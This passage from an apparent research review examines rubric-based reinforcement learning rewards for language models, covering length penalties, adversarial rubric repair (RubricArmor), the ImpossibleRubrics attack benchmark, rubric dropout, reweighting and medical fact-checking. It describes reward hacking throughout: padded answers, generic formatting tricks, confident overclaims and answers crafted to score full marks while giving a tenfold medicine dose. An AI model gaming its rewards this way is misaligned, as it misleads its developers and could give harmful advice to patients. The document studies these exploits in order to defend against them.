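| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.3 Instant rises from 47.9 to 49.6 because its answers average 1,724 characters.

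Longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations where users had reported factual errors. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer.

The adjustment deducts the same amount for every character, whether it belongs to useful detail or padding. It is also based on fairly moderate-length answers from OpenAI's own models. Applied to the 11,700-character answers that the weighted sum produced in the ProRubric study, the HealthBench rate would deduct 58 points from a policy that scored about 32.

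OpenAI presents the formula as a way to report scores. If a developer added it to a GRPO training reward, the 2,000-character baseline would cancel out, because GRPO compares answers to the same question, and only the per-character penalty would matter. At the HealthBench rate, a criterion worth 10 points out of 100 offsets the penalty on up to about 1,670 characters. The policy answering the frightened parent could therefore still raise its reward by adding a few paragraphs on fluids, which earn 1 of the rubric's 10 points.

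At the other extreme, a blank answer would have a 12-point advantage over one of 2,000 characters. If a weak policy's answers to a hard question usually earned less than that, the policy would score higher by writing nothing. Penalizing only length above a limit would remove this incentive, but the developer would have to choose a limit for each kind of question, since a survey of case law needs more room than a warning about a feverish baby.

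Shorter answers aren't necessarily better. Halving the response limit in the ProRubric study barely improved appropriateness, because the policy had less room but was still rewarded for filling it with content that met easy criteria.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Waiting for a policy to discover each trick can waste a training run. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for tricks beforehand. Their method, RubricArmor, works on one question at a time:

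1. A model drafts a rubric from the question.
2. An attacker reads the rubric and writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion but seriously fail the task. It also describes the failure.
3. The grader marks the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge decides whether the described failure is real and serious. This judge sees the question and the answer but not the rubric.
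4. If the judge confirms the failure, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this failure and similar ones. The method keeps the change if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria have survived.
5. The attacker tries again, using a record of past attempts. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

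In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a check on the city's location. An attack on the fever rubric could similarly combine the right advice about urgent assessment with a wrong dose of medicine. A check on the dose would catch that error, but the next attack could use a different false statement.

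Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| First-draft rubrics | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes a flaw but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes an answer without a deliberate flaw | 72.8% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

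The strongest earlier method scored 74.0%, so deliberately bad answers seem to help. The third version also skipped the quality judge, however, so some of the last gain may come from confirming that flaws are real. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, which suggests the gains came mostly from better criteria.

RubricArmor also improved training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 general chat questions and tested them on three general benchmarks, where RubricArmor led in 13 of 15 comparisons. For one model, a rival method had a slightly higher raw win rate, but RubricArmor led after correction for length or style.

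They then tested the same policies on HealthBench-Hard, using their own averaging method:

| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.2 | 28.9 | 35.3 |
| First drafts | 25.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 |
| Best of the other methods for that model | 26.6 | 30.8 | 37.2 |
| RubricArmor | 27.2 | 32.2 | 37.9 |

RubricArmor beat first-draft rubrics by about 2 points for each model on physicians' criteria not used in training. On the accuracy criteria alone, however, another method did better for both Qwen2.5 models. The test did not correct for length or include judges without a rubric. Because the training questions were general chat, the results don't show whether attacking and repairing medical rubrics would reduce gaming in medical training.

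The rule for accepting a repair is also lenient. It only requires the bad answer to lose some credit, and all criteria have equal weight. If the bad answer fails one of five criteria, it still scores 80%. An honest answer that misses two minor criteria would score 60%, so training could keep favouring the bad one.

The rule also doesn't require good answers to pass the new rubric. Instead, a reviewer model reads the revised criteria. A medical or legal developer could add a stricter check by grading a few expert-approved answers before and after each repair. By default, one model fills every role except the grader, so a medical error that this model doesn't recognise is likely to remain after all seven rounds.

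The attacker's failure to find another trick offers only limited reassurance. In Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy levelled off after several rounds, as the attacks stopped producing useful repairs. A policy in training tries many more answers than the attacker and may find an exploit by chance. Developers can add criteria during training when this happens, but a rubric repaired beforehand at least starts with fewer known weaknesses.

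### Questions that the evidence can't answer

Some exploits arise because the question asks for more certainty than the evidence supports. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks of this kind. Each pairs a small set of documents with a question that asks for a conclusion the documents can't support. A hidden certificate lists what an honest answer must say and must not claim.

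One model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 then writes an answer designed to score well on that rubric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades it alongside a prepared honest answer. The attack succeeds if the designed answer scores at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, in a final check, finds that the designed answer violates the certificate.

One task asks for a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients, so an honest answer explains that nobody can calculate the figure. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave 15 points for stating a percentage, 15 for avoiding any hedging and 20 for answering 0.0% because there were no trials. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.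 Because a rule against hedging can itself be exploited, the invented legal criterion above accepts an answer that names the missing fact.

Across 150 tasks, the attacker beat the rubrics of 11 models between 8% and 26% of the time. On 45 harder tasks, which Qin and colleagues selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates were 36% to 98%. The attacker never beat rubrics based directly on the certificates on those harder tasks, but this partly follows from the test's design, because the same certificates determine what counts as a violation.

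A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers lost on 64% of the hard tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the 11 models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can give an attacker a list of false claims to make. The four best models' rubrics were also specific, so detail doesn't always have this effect.

A general warning to the rubric writer helped less than a specific criterion would. Qin and colleagues told three models to make their rubrics reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming. The attacker's success rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5's rubrics, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol's, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5's. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after correcting for three comparisons.

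The absolute success rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers for violations. With the same attacks and scores on the same 45 rubrics, the rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. A developer running a similar test should therefore have an expert read some of the disputed answers before deciding that a rubric is safe.

An instructed attacker is also a harsher test than ordinary use. In a small follow-up, a model that never saw the rubrics wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. For five tasks, it wrote no honest answer. For the other 13, the top-scoring answer was always honest. Reinforcement learning probably falls between these two tests, since the policy isn't told to deceive but gradually learns whatever scores well.

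Criteria that penalize overclaiming could make a policy too cautious. Qin and colleagues tested for this with 48 questions that the documents did answer. Rubrics from three Claude models ranked the correct answer above both a polished refusal and a confident error in all 144 cases. But the test was easy, since even the crude rubric never ranked either bad answer first. Qin and colleagues also didn't repeat the test with the rubrics written under the extra warning, where excessive caution was most likely.

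A denial can also be an overclaim. An early certificate for a question about vitamin D and mortality accepted a confident answer that the vitamin has no effect, although the evidence was too weak to say either way. Qin and colleagues rewrote the certificate to reject unsupported claims in both directions. A medical or legal rubric can do the same, and can add a criterion that requires a direct answer whenever the facts are sufficient, so that a policy can't satisfy the rubric by refusing every difficult question.

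## Changing the rubric during training

Repairing a rubric before training removes the exploits that someone has already found. If the criteria then stay the same, the policy has the whole training run to find the others. To counter this, developers have tried scoring a different random subset of the existing criteria at each step, or writing new criteria during training based on the policy's current answers.

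### A fixed list is a stable target

Some criteria, such as a requirement that the answer be well organised, appear almost unchanged in thousands of rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* describes how a policy can exploit one of these by learning to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which earns the points whatever the summary contains. Each update then makes the habit more likely. Criteria specific to one question are harder to exploit this way. The main runs in that paper lasted 600 steps, or about 1.3 passes through the training questions, so most question-specific criteria came up only once or twice, while the generic ones came up at every step.

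*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes reward hacking as overfitting to one brittle version of a rubric. Two physicians would write different rubrics for the same question, and both might be reasonable. A policy trained for long enough on one of them also learns its quirks.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, adapts a standard technique for training neural networks, which switches off random units so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Here, the reward ignores a random share $f$ of the criteria at each step but always keeps at least three:

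$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

The mask $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ counts toward the reward and 0 if it doesn't. The grader still judges all the criteria in one request, so the amount of grading stays the same and the developer can keep recording the full score.

All the answers to a question share one mask at each step. Otherwise, their scores would partly reflect which criteria each mask happened to drop, and comparing them would mean little. With the fever rubric's five criteria, for example, dropping about half while keeping at least three means dropping two. If the mask drops the causes and the line about professionals (D and E), the short answer scores higher, 5/6 to 3/6. If it drops urgent assessment and fluids (A and C), the long answer scores higher, 6/6 to 2/6.

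Of the ten possible masks, the long answer wins under five, the short answer wins under three, and they tie under two. An answer that met all five criteria would beat the short one under every mask, so dropout makes only narrow leads unreliable.

The general version of this argument uses the advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the verdict on answer $i$ for criterion $j$, minus the group's average verdict on that criterion. Up to a constant, the advantage is then $u_i = \sum_j m_j w_j \delta_{ij}$. If the mask drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, its mean and variance are

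$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_j w_j\delta_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\delta_{ij}^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every answer's advantage by the same factor, which GRPO would cancel when it divides by the group's standard deviation. But the variance of an answer's lead depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose two answers are each 6 points above the group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points, but their standard deviations are 3 and about 1.2. The first answer loses its whole lead half the time, and the second loses it only once in 64 times.

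(The argument is approximate, because the standard deviation that GRPO divides by also changes with the mask.)

Dropout therefore does little to change the average direction of training. The long answer about the baby still wins more often than it loses, so dropout can't repair a rubric that gives too little weight to urgent care. It adds noise, mostly where one answer outscores another because of a single criterion. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that this noise keeps a shortcut from being reliably reinforced, but calls this an intuition, not an established mechanism. This is open to some doubt, because a training step covers many questions and a criterion about organisation survives on roughly half of them, so the bulleted summary still earns some reward at every step.

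The reward for urgent advice also depends on one criterion, so dropout makes it noisy too. The paper mentions exempting essential criteria from dropout but does not test this. In the fever rubric, always keeping criterion A and dropping two of the other four would put the short answer ahead under three of the six possible masks, behind under one, and tied under two. This works because it raises A's weight relative to the other criteria, which a developer could also do directly.

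### What dropout did to medical answers

*Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to the 1,000 questions in HealthBench-Hard. In the 8B run without dropout, the reference score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72.

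The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8B policy, with over-crediting as a share of all criteria.

| Training reward | Late reference score | Over-crediting |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| 20% dropped | 28.7 | 39.5% |
| 30% dropped | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| 40% dropped | 28.5 | 38.5% |
| 50% dropped | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| 60% dropped | 27.7 | 37.8% |
| Reweighted by disagreement (POW3R) | 27.0 | 42.2% |

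Dropping half the criteria raised the late score by about 2 points. The gain was larger on science questions, where the late score rose from 50.4 to 57.4. Every late answer from the ordinary policy there reached the length limit, and the dropout policies kept more variety in their wording.

At step 600, the 8B medical policy trained with half the criteria dropped met 44.0% of HealthBench's context-awareness criteria, which assess whether an answer fits the user's situation, compared with 31.3% for the ordinary policy. The two policies met nearly the same share of communication criteria (35.9% and 35.4%). In the 4B runs, context awareness was almost the same with half the criteria dropped as with none (34.5% and 34.0%), so the apparent shift from style to substance in the 8B policy may not hold at other model sizes.

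With 60% of the criteria dropped, the late score was half a point below the ordinary run's, although over-crediting was still lower. According to *Rubric Dropout*, the criteria left at each step no longer covered what makes an answer good. That run also ended early, so its late average only includes checkpoints up to step 540. Scores in the other runs were falling by then, so later checkpoints would probably have lowered the average further.

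The suitable share of criteria to drop will depend on the length of the rubric. Dropping half the criteria in an average RubricHub medical rubric leaves about 15. The same rate would leave eight or nine in a typical PRBench legal rubric, and about four in the shorter medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used.

Most of these results come from single runs. The exception is the 4B medical policy, which shows how much chance can affect the score. Its late score was 23.2 without dropout. With 50% dropout, one run scored 26.2, which gives the 3-point gain in the paper's main comparison, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. The consistency of the results is better evidence than any one difference. Across three model sizes, two subjects and two dropout rates, dropout raised the late score in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

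In a separate experiment, reported in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GPT-5.5 as the grader. To save money, they tried grading only a random half of the criteria. This lowered the share of criteria that the policy met by 2.3 percentage points on average across four datasets, and from 67.7% to 65.9% on the medical one. In *Rubric Dropout*, the full-rubric reward on training questions fell only from 98.0% to 97.6%, but scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show.

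The two experiments also differed in their graders and in what they measured. Yazdani and colleagues used a strong grader, so dropout probably had less over-crediting to prevent. Their score was the share of criteria met, which can rise even if the answers are no better overall. Dropout seems to be a remedy for weak graders, and a developer who can afford a strong one may get worse results by using it.

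### Dropping similar criteria together

Dropout works badly on a repetitive rubric. If three criteria cover the same requirement and the mask drops each independently with a probability of 50%, the requirement disappears in only 12.5% of steps. In the other steps, at least one criterion still rewards the same behaviour. Block Dropout, the paper's remedy, keeps or drops all three together, so the requirement disappears in 50% of steps.

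The method builds the blocks once, before training. A small language model turns each criterion's text into a vector, and the method links any two criteria whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. Linked criteria form a block, but the method breaks up any block that contains more than about 40% of the list. At each step, it drops randomly chosen blocks until it has removed about half of the total weight.

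One medical rubric covers a question about the usual age for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation in young children. The question needs a one-line answer, but the rubric has 16 criteria, grouped into five blocks. The only two criteria that ask for a short, focused answer are in the same block, so when Block Dropout removes that block, nothing in the rubric discourages padding. This happens about twice as often as it would if each criterion were dropped independently with 50% probability, which would remove both in about a quarter of training steps.

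In training, block dropout did better than independent dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The gain for the 8B medical policy was 0.8 points, and over-crediting fell by a further 2.7 points. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, is doubtful because it comes from the second run of each method, where block dropout scored 25.9 and independent dropout 23.1. In the first runs, independent dropout was ahead, 26.2 to 25.1.

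### Reweighting by disagreement

A developer can change the criteria's weights according to what the policy can still learn, instead of dropping criteria at random. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that using fixed weights confuses how much a criterion matters to people with how useful it currently is for training. Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation but gives more weight in training to criteria on which the policy's current answers score differently.

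*RuACT* (2026) uses a simple version of this idea for comparison with its own method. If a share $p_j$ of the group meets criterion $j$, its weight is multiplied by

$$a_j = 1 + 2p_j(1-p_j)$$

The multiplier is 1.5 when half the answers meet the criterion and 1 when all or none do. Suppose 2 of 16 answers about the baby recommend urgent assessment and 8 include the line about professionals. The weight of urgent assessment rises from 3 to about 3.7, and that of the routine line rises from 2 to 3. The line was worth two thirds as much as the urgent advice and is now worth more than four fifths. The multiplier also raises the weight of a shortcut while it is spreading through the policy's answers, because some answers have it and others don't.

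*Rubric Dropout* offers the same explanation for POW3R's result in the medical runs, where POW3R had the lowest late score (27.0) and the most over-crediting. Its best checkpoint scored 31.0, close to the ordinary run's 31.2, so the harm came after the peak. Tyagi is an author of both papers, which makes an unfair test less likely. But the tested version differed slightly from the published one, because it didn't balance weights within categories (RubricHub has no category labels) or smooth the weights over time.

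Yazdani and colleagues found the opposite. With GPT-5.5 as the grader, POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than the ordinary weighted sum, averaged over their four datasets. If a grader is usually right, the criteria on which it scores a group's answers differently reflect real differences between them, but if it is easy to fool, the scores may also differ because some answers use a trick. This difference between graders would explain both results, although no experiment has varied only the grader.

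Yazdani and colleagues' own method goes beyond reweighting by borrowing from the theory of exam design, which treats each question as evidence about a student's ability. A small network reads each criterion and estimates how hard it is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The method updates these estimates as the policy changes. The reward is the level of quality that best explains an answer's verdicts on all the criteria. With Qwen3.5-4B, the method scored 1.7 points higher than the weighted sum, but with two other policies the difference was 0.2 points or less.

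The trained policies' answers were also shorter in all 12 comparisons, which is encouraging because length is the most common exploit. The method can also choose which criteria to grade. Grading only the most informative half gave average scores within 0.1 points of the ordinary method with full grading, so it is a better way to save money than grading a random half. However, the method assumes that a better answer is more likely to meet every criterion. A rubric that rewards both thorough coverage and brevity breaks that assumption.

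### Dropout or an earlier stop

The case for dropout is weaker if training can be stopped early. The ordinary 8B medical run peaked at 31.2, above the late average of 30.1 with half the criteria dropped. Block Dropout's further 0.8 points would bring that average to about 30.9, still below the peak. On science questions, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late average of 57.4 with dropout.

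This comparison slightly favours stopping, because the peak is the best of 30 noisy checkpoints, whereas the late average isn't selected for its score. Comparing peaks with peaks is fairer. On that measure, the 8B medical policies were nearly tied, and dropout's peak was 2.3 points higher in science. A developer who can find the peak therefore gains little from dropout in medicine and perhaps slightly more in science.

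Dropout is more useful when the peak is hard to find. The reference grader in these runs cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader, so a developer may be able to afford only a few checks. In law, there may be no reference score that anyone trusts. A run may also need to continue because the policy is still improving at other tasks it is learning. In these cases, dropout helps limit the damage from stopping too late, and it needs only one changed line in the reward code and no extra grading.

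Dropping criteria during training only partly prevents the decline. The science policy trained with half the criteria dropped still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 for the policy trained without dropout. In medical and science runs extended to two passes through the data, the dropout policies stayed ahead, so dropout does more than delay the same decline by a few hundred steps.

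### Comparing pairs of answers

Dropout can't penalise anything that the original list leaves out. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add the missing criteria during training. Their example is a chemistry question on how to test for carbon dioxide, with a criterion that rewards saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid gets full marks, and so does one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to the gas. The rubric covers neither detail, but the difference is easy to see when the two answers are side by side.

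At each training step, the method does the following for every question:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a control model writes another eight. The control is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. A model, o3-mini, compares the answers in eight pairs. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The instructions forbid it to add requirements from its own knowledge.
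3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the policy's answers on the original and new criteria together.

The next time the question comes up, the method starts again from the original list. For the feverish baby, comparing an old answer that opens with "go to hospital now" with a new one that opens with a list of causes could produce a criterion about where the urgent advice appears.

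Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. If $g_U$ is the training gradient under the true reward and $g_R$ the gradient under the listed criteria alone, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

where $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the criteria that matter but are missing. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. The proof assumes that every listed criterion belongs to the true reward, so it offers no protection against a new criterion that is wrong.

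They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with human-written rubrics and tested it with other human-written rubrics that contained none of the new criteria. On expert science and maths questions, the score rose from 39.2 with the original rubrics to 41.5 with the new criteria, and on general questions it rose from 61.0 to 63.2. They did not test the model on medical or legal questions, and the closest they came to health was the biology questions in the expert set.

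Length may account for part of the improvement. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but after correction for length it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. A model that compares two answers will often write a criterion that rewards something extra in one of them, which would encourage the padding that the method is supposed to prevent.

The method also adds a lot of work. Adding eight criteria increases the amount of grading by about 45% on the expert rubrics and 75% on the shorter general ones. Each question also needs eight comparisons in each pass through the data, which makes about 45,000 comparisons for 1,864 expert questions over three passes.

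### Criteria that evolve with the policy

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent to search the web and write long answers with citations. Before training, their system searches for material on each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write criteria that stay in force throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the sampled answers and the agent's search results, then writes two more kinds of criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information that the existing list doesn't mention. Negative criteria penalise bad habits that several answers share, such as copying a source word for word to make the citations look precise.

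To keep the list short, the system scores the answers on each evolving criterion and deletes any criterion on which all the answers score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top few. This reduces the amount of grading, but it also deletes penalties that have worked. Once no answer in the group copies its sources, all the answers score the same on the criterion against copying, and the system deletes it. If copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. The system would also delete a criterion that no answer meets yet, so any criterion essential to patient safety belongs in the persistent set.

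The agent's HealthBench score rose from 38.1 before reinforcement learning to 52.8 after. Little of this is due to evolving criteria. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the persistent criteria, the average over HealthBench and two other benchmarks was at most about 2 points lower, although the gap was widening as training went on. They don't report that comparison for HealthBench alone, and they didn't correct for length.

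The source of the criteria seems to matter more in health. In a shorter test with fixed lists, criteria written without search lowered the HealthBench score from 37.5 to 34.8, while search-based ones left it nearly unchanged at 37.9. In another test, the team replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the agent from. After 1,000 steps, the agent had gained 1.6 points on HealthBench with Qwen writing and grading the criteria, compared with 4.1 with the GPT models. The average gain across all four benchmarks fell less, from 5.7 points with the GPT models to 4.4 with Qwen.

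The final run took 27,000 GPU hours, or about 70 days on the 16 GPUs the team normally used. Training with a fixed rubric would also have taken much of that time, because an agent that searches the web is slow to produce each answer.

### Separating excellent answers from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* takes its new criteria from other models' answers, and finishes the rubric before training begins. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a standard result about the best policy that training can reach when it has to pay for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

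$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the original model. Suppose the original model's answers have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, about 63% of the policy's answers come from the original top tenth by reward, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. Mistakes in ranking poor answers therefore hardly matter, but mistakes in telling excellent answers from good ones strongly affect what the trained policy produces.

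Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4.1 draft a rubric for each question. They collect answers from stronger models and score them with the draft. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to tell them apart, and the process repeats with the revised rubric. In one medical case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the revision added a requirement to say that the patient needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer met that requirement.

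Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on 5,000 medical questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. For the win rates below, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model from the same family.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 10.8% | 17.2 |
| First draft | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 |
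| Revised with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Revised with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Revised with four such pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

A pair of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the HealthBench score, while a pair from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite slightly lowered it. Training to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, without a rubric, gave a score of 30.0, the same as training on the first-draft rubrics.

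GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the answers for the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that differences in preference between the writer and the judge wouldn't affect the results, but it means that the win rates can't be used to detect problems GPT-4.1 overlooks. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote those criteria.

In longer runs, policies trained on the first drafts peaked early and then declined quickly on both measures. The best rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but didn't prevent it. The team found a similar pattern when it tested on PRBench's finance questions, but it did not train on legal questions.

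Revision takes much less work than comparing answers throughout training, because it needs only four comparisons per question, while Rezaei and colleagues' method needs 24 over three passes. Its main extra requirement is a pool of 16 answers per question from strong models. Revision has also performed well against newer methods. In the general chat tests of *RubricArmor* (2026), it was the strongest competing method for one small policy, and RubricArmor's length-corrected win rate was only about 7% higher in relative terms.

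### When the rubric drifts

Dropout uses only criteria from the original list, so it can't change what the list rewards. Methods that write new criteria can, but the model that writes them may miss the same errors as the policy. If neither model has learned that a fever is dangerous in a six-week-old baby, no new criterion will mention it. Comparing sampled answers has a similar limit because it reveals only differences, so it can't expose a wrong dose that every answer shares.

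The choice of control model affects which bad habits the comparison can reveal. If the control is the policy from the previous step, a habit that developed gradually over 200 steps will appear in both answers. The original model would still lack the habit. Rezaei and colleagues got similar results with both. The previous policy did slightly better on most measures, but the original model gave a higher length-corrected win rate (31.5% compared with 30.4%) and more wins on expert questions (61.0% compared with 56.5%).

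New criteria also dilute the old ones. Urgent assessment is worth 3 of the 10 points in the fever rubric. If a model adds eight criteria worth 2 points each, the total rises to 26 and urgent assessment drops from 30% of the points to less than 12%, although no expert decided it should matter less. A developer could prevent this by capping the combined weight of the new criteria.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer with GRPO alongside the policy, which gives the writer still more freedom. Because the writer has its own reward, it could learn to game that reward by producing rubrics that score well without describing better answers.

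Changing the rubric also makes the training score hard to interpret. Suppose an answer earns 7 of 10 points (0.70) at step 100. By step 200, the rubric has two more criteria worth 3 points each. The same answer now scores 7/16 (0.44) if it meets neither and 13/16 (0.81) if it meets both. GRPO can still compare answers within a step, because they are all scored on the same criteria, but a rising or falling curve no longer shows whether the policy is improving. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better results on their benchmarks. A developer who changes the rubric should therefore keep a copy of the original, score every saved checkpoint on it, and leave those scores out of the reward.

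These methods produce criteria faster than experts can review them. Writing eight new criteria for each of 1,864 questions in each of three passes produces about 45,000, nearly five times the number of legal criteria in PRBench. Experts could at least review a random sample to estimate how often the criteria are wrong. A revised rubric that stays fixed during training, as in *Chasing the Tail*, is easier to check because a physician or lawyer can read the final version before training begins.

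## Checking medical facts the rubric does not list

No list of criteria covers every factual error. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample criterion for a question about whether a three-year-old on acetaminophen can also take a combination cold medicine. The answer must warn that the two products overlap and that the combined dose can damage the liver. An answer could give this warning but state the child's dose as 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of 15. It would still meet the criterion, although a parent who followed it would give ten times the right amount.

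Rubric training can make such errors more common. Ratings of factual correctness fell in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a large medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, suggests that once a policy meets the common criteria, it can gain more points only by adding rarer clinical details, which raises the risk of error. In one Baichuan run that used only rubric rewards, the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. Baichuan and others have therefore added a second check that covers the answer's factual claims even when no criterion mentions them.

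### From an answer to a set of verdicts

The check usually works as follows:

1. An extractor model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. "It can harm the liver" becomes "Too much acetaminophen can harm the liver."
2. The extractor drops sentences with nothing to verify, such as expressions of sympathy, and removes repeats.
3. A search finds passages about each claim in drug labels, textbooks, guidelines or research papers.
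4. A verifier model compares the claim with the passages and marks it supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. A formula turns the marks into a number, which becomes part of the reward.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change its meaning. If "call an ambulance if the child is hard to wake" becomes "call an ambulance", the verifier judges advice that the answer never gave. *MedScore* (2025), a method for evaluating medical answers, counts a lost condition as an extraction error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains its extractor with a reward that checks whether each claim keeps its conditions, dates and scope.

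Good extractors rarely make serious mistakes. *VetScore* (2026), a fact-checking method for veterinary answers, reviewed 120 segments by hand and found problems in 11, most of them minor. But training needs a faster extractor. The Baichuan team found GPT-5 too slow and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The small model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, compared with 30.5% for a similar model without that training. Later steps cannot penalise an error that the extractor misses, such as a wrong dose.

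Developers also have to decide how heavily to penalise claims that can't be verified. *Baichuan-M3* penalises them in training as heavily as false ones, which discourages fabrication but also true statements about rare conditions that the search can't confirm. *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts a claim without direct evidence if it reflects medical consensus and nothing contradicts it. This is less likely to penalise ordinary medical facts, but the verdict then depends on the verifier model's medical knowledge.

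### Adding, multiplying or failing the answer

Suppose an answer meets 8 of 10 equally weighted criteria and makes 20 claims, of which 3 are false. One is the tenfold dose, and the other two are harmless. The rubric alone gives a reward of 0.80. The table compares three ways to include factual accuracy in the reward, and shows how the reward changes if the policy either corrects the dose or leaves it wrong and adds 20 trivially true claims.

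| Rule | As written | Dose corrected | Trivial claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a factual term (minus the share of false claims) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Multiply by the share of correct claims | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Give 0 for any dangerous error | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Under the first two rules, padding the answer raises the score more than correcting the dose does. Both rules count the wrong dose as one false claim in 20, no worse than a wrong date. The two rules differ mainly in how they score weak answers. If an answer meets only 3 of 10 criteria and 15% of its claims are false, the factual term lowers its score by 0.15, but multiplication lowers it by less than 0.05.

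Failing the answer works like a failure clause that covers every claim in it. Of the three rules, only this one makes the dose decisive. Like other all-or-nothing rules, it magnifies grading errors. If the verifier independently marks 1% of true claims as dangerous, an answer with 20 correct claims fails 18% of the time. A physician would also have to define "dangerous." A developer could combine the rules by giving zero for errors in a short list of high-risk categories, such as doses and drug interactions, and subtracting a smaller penalty for other errors.

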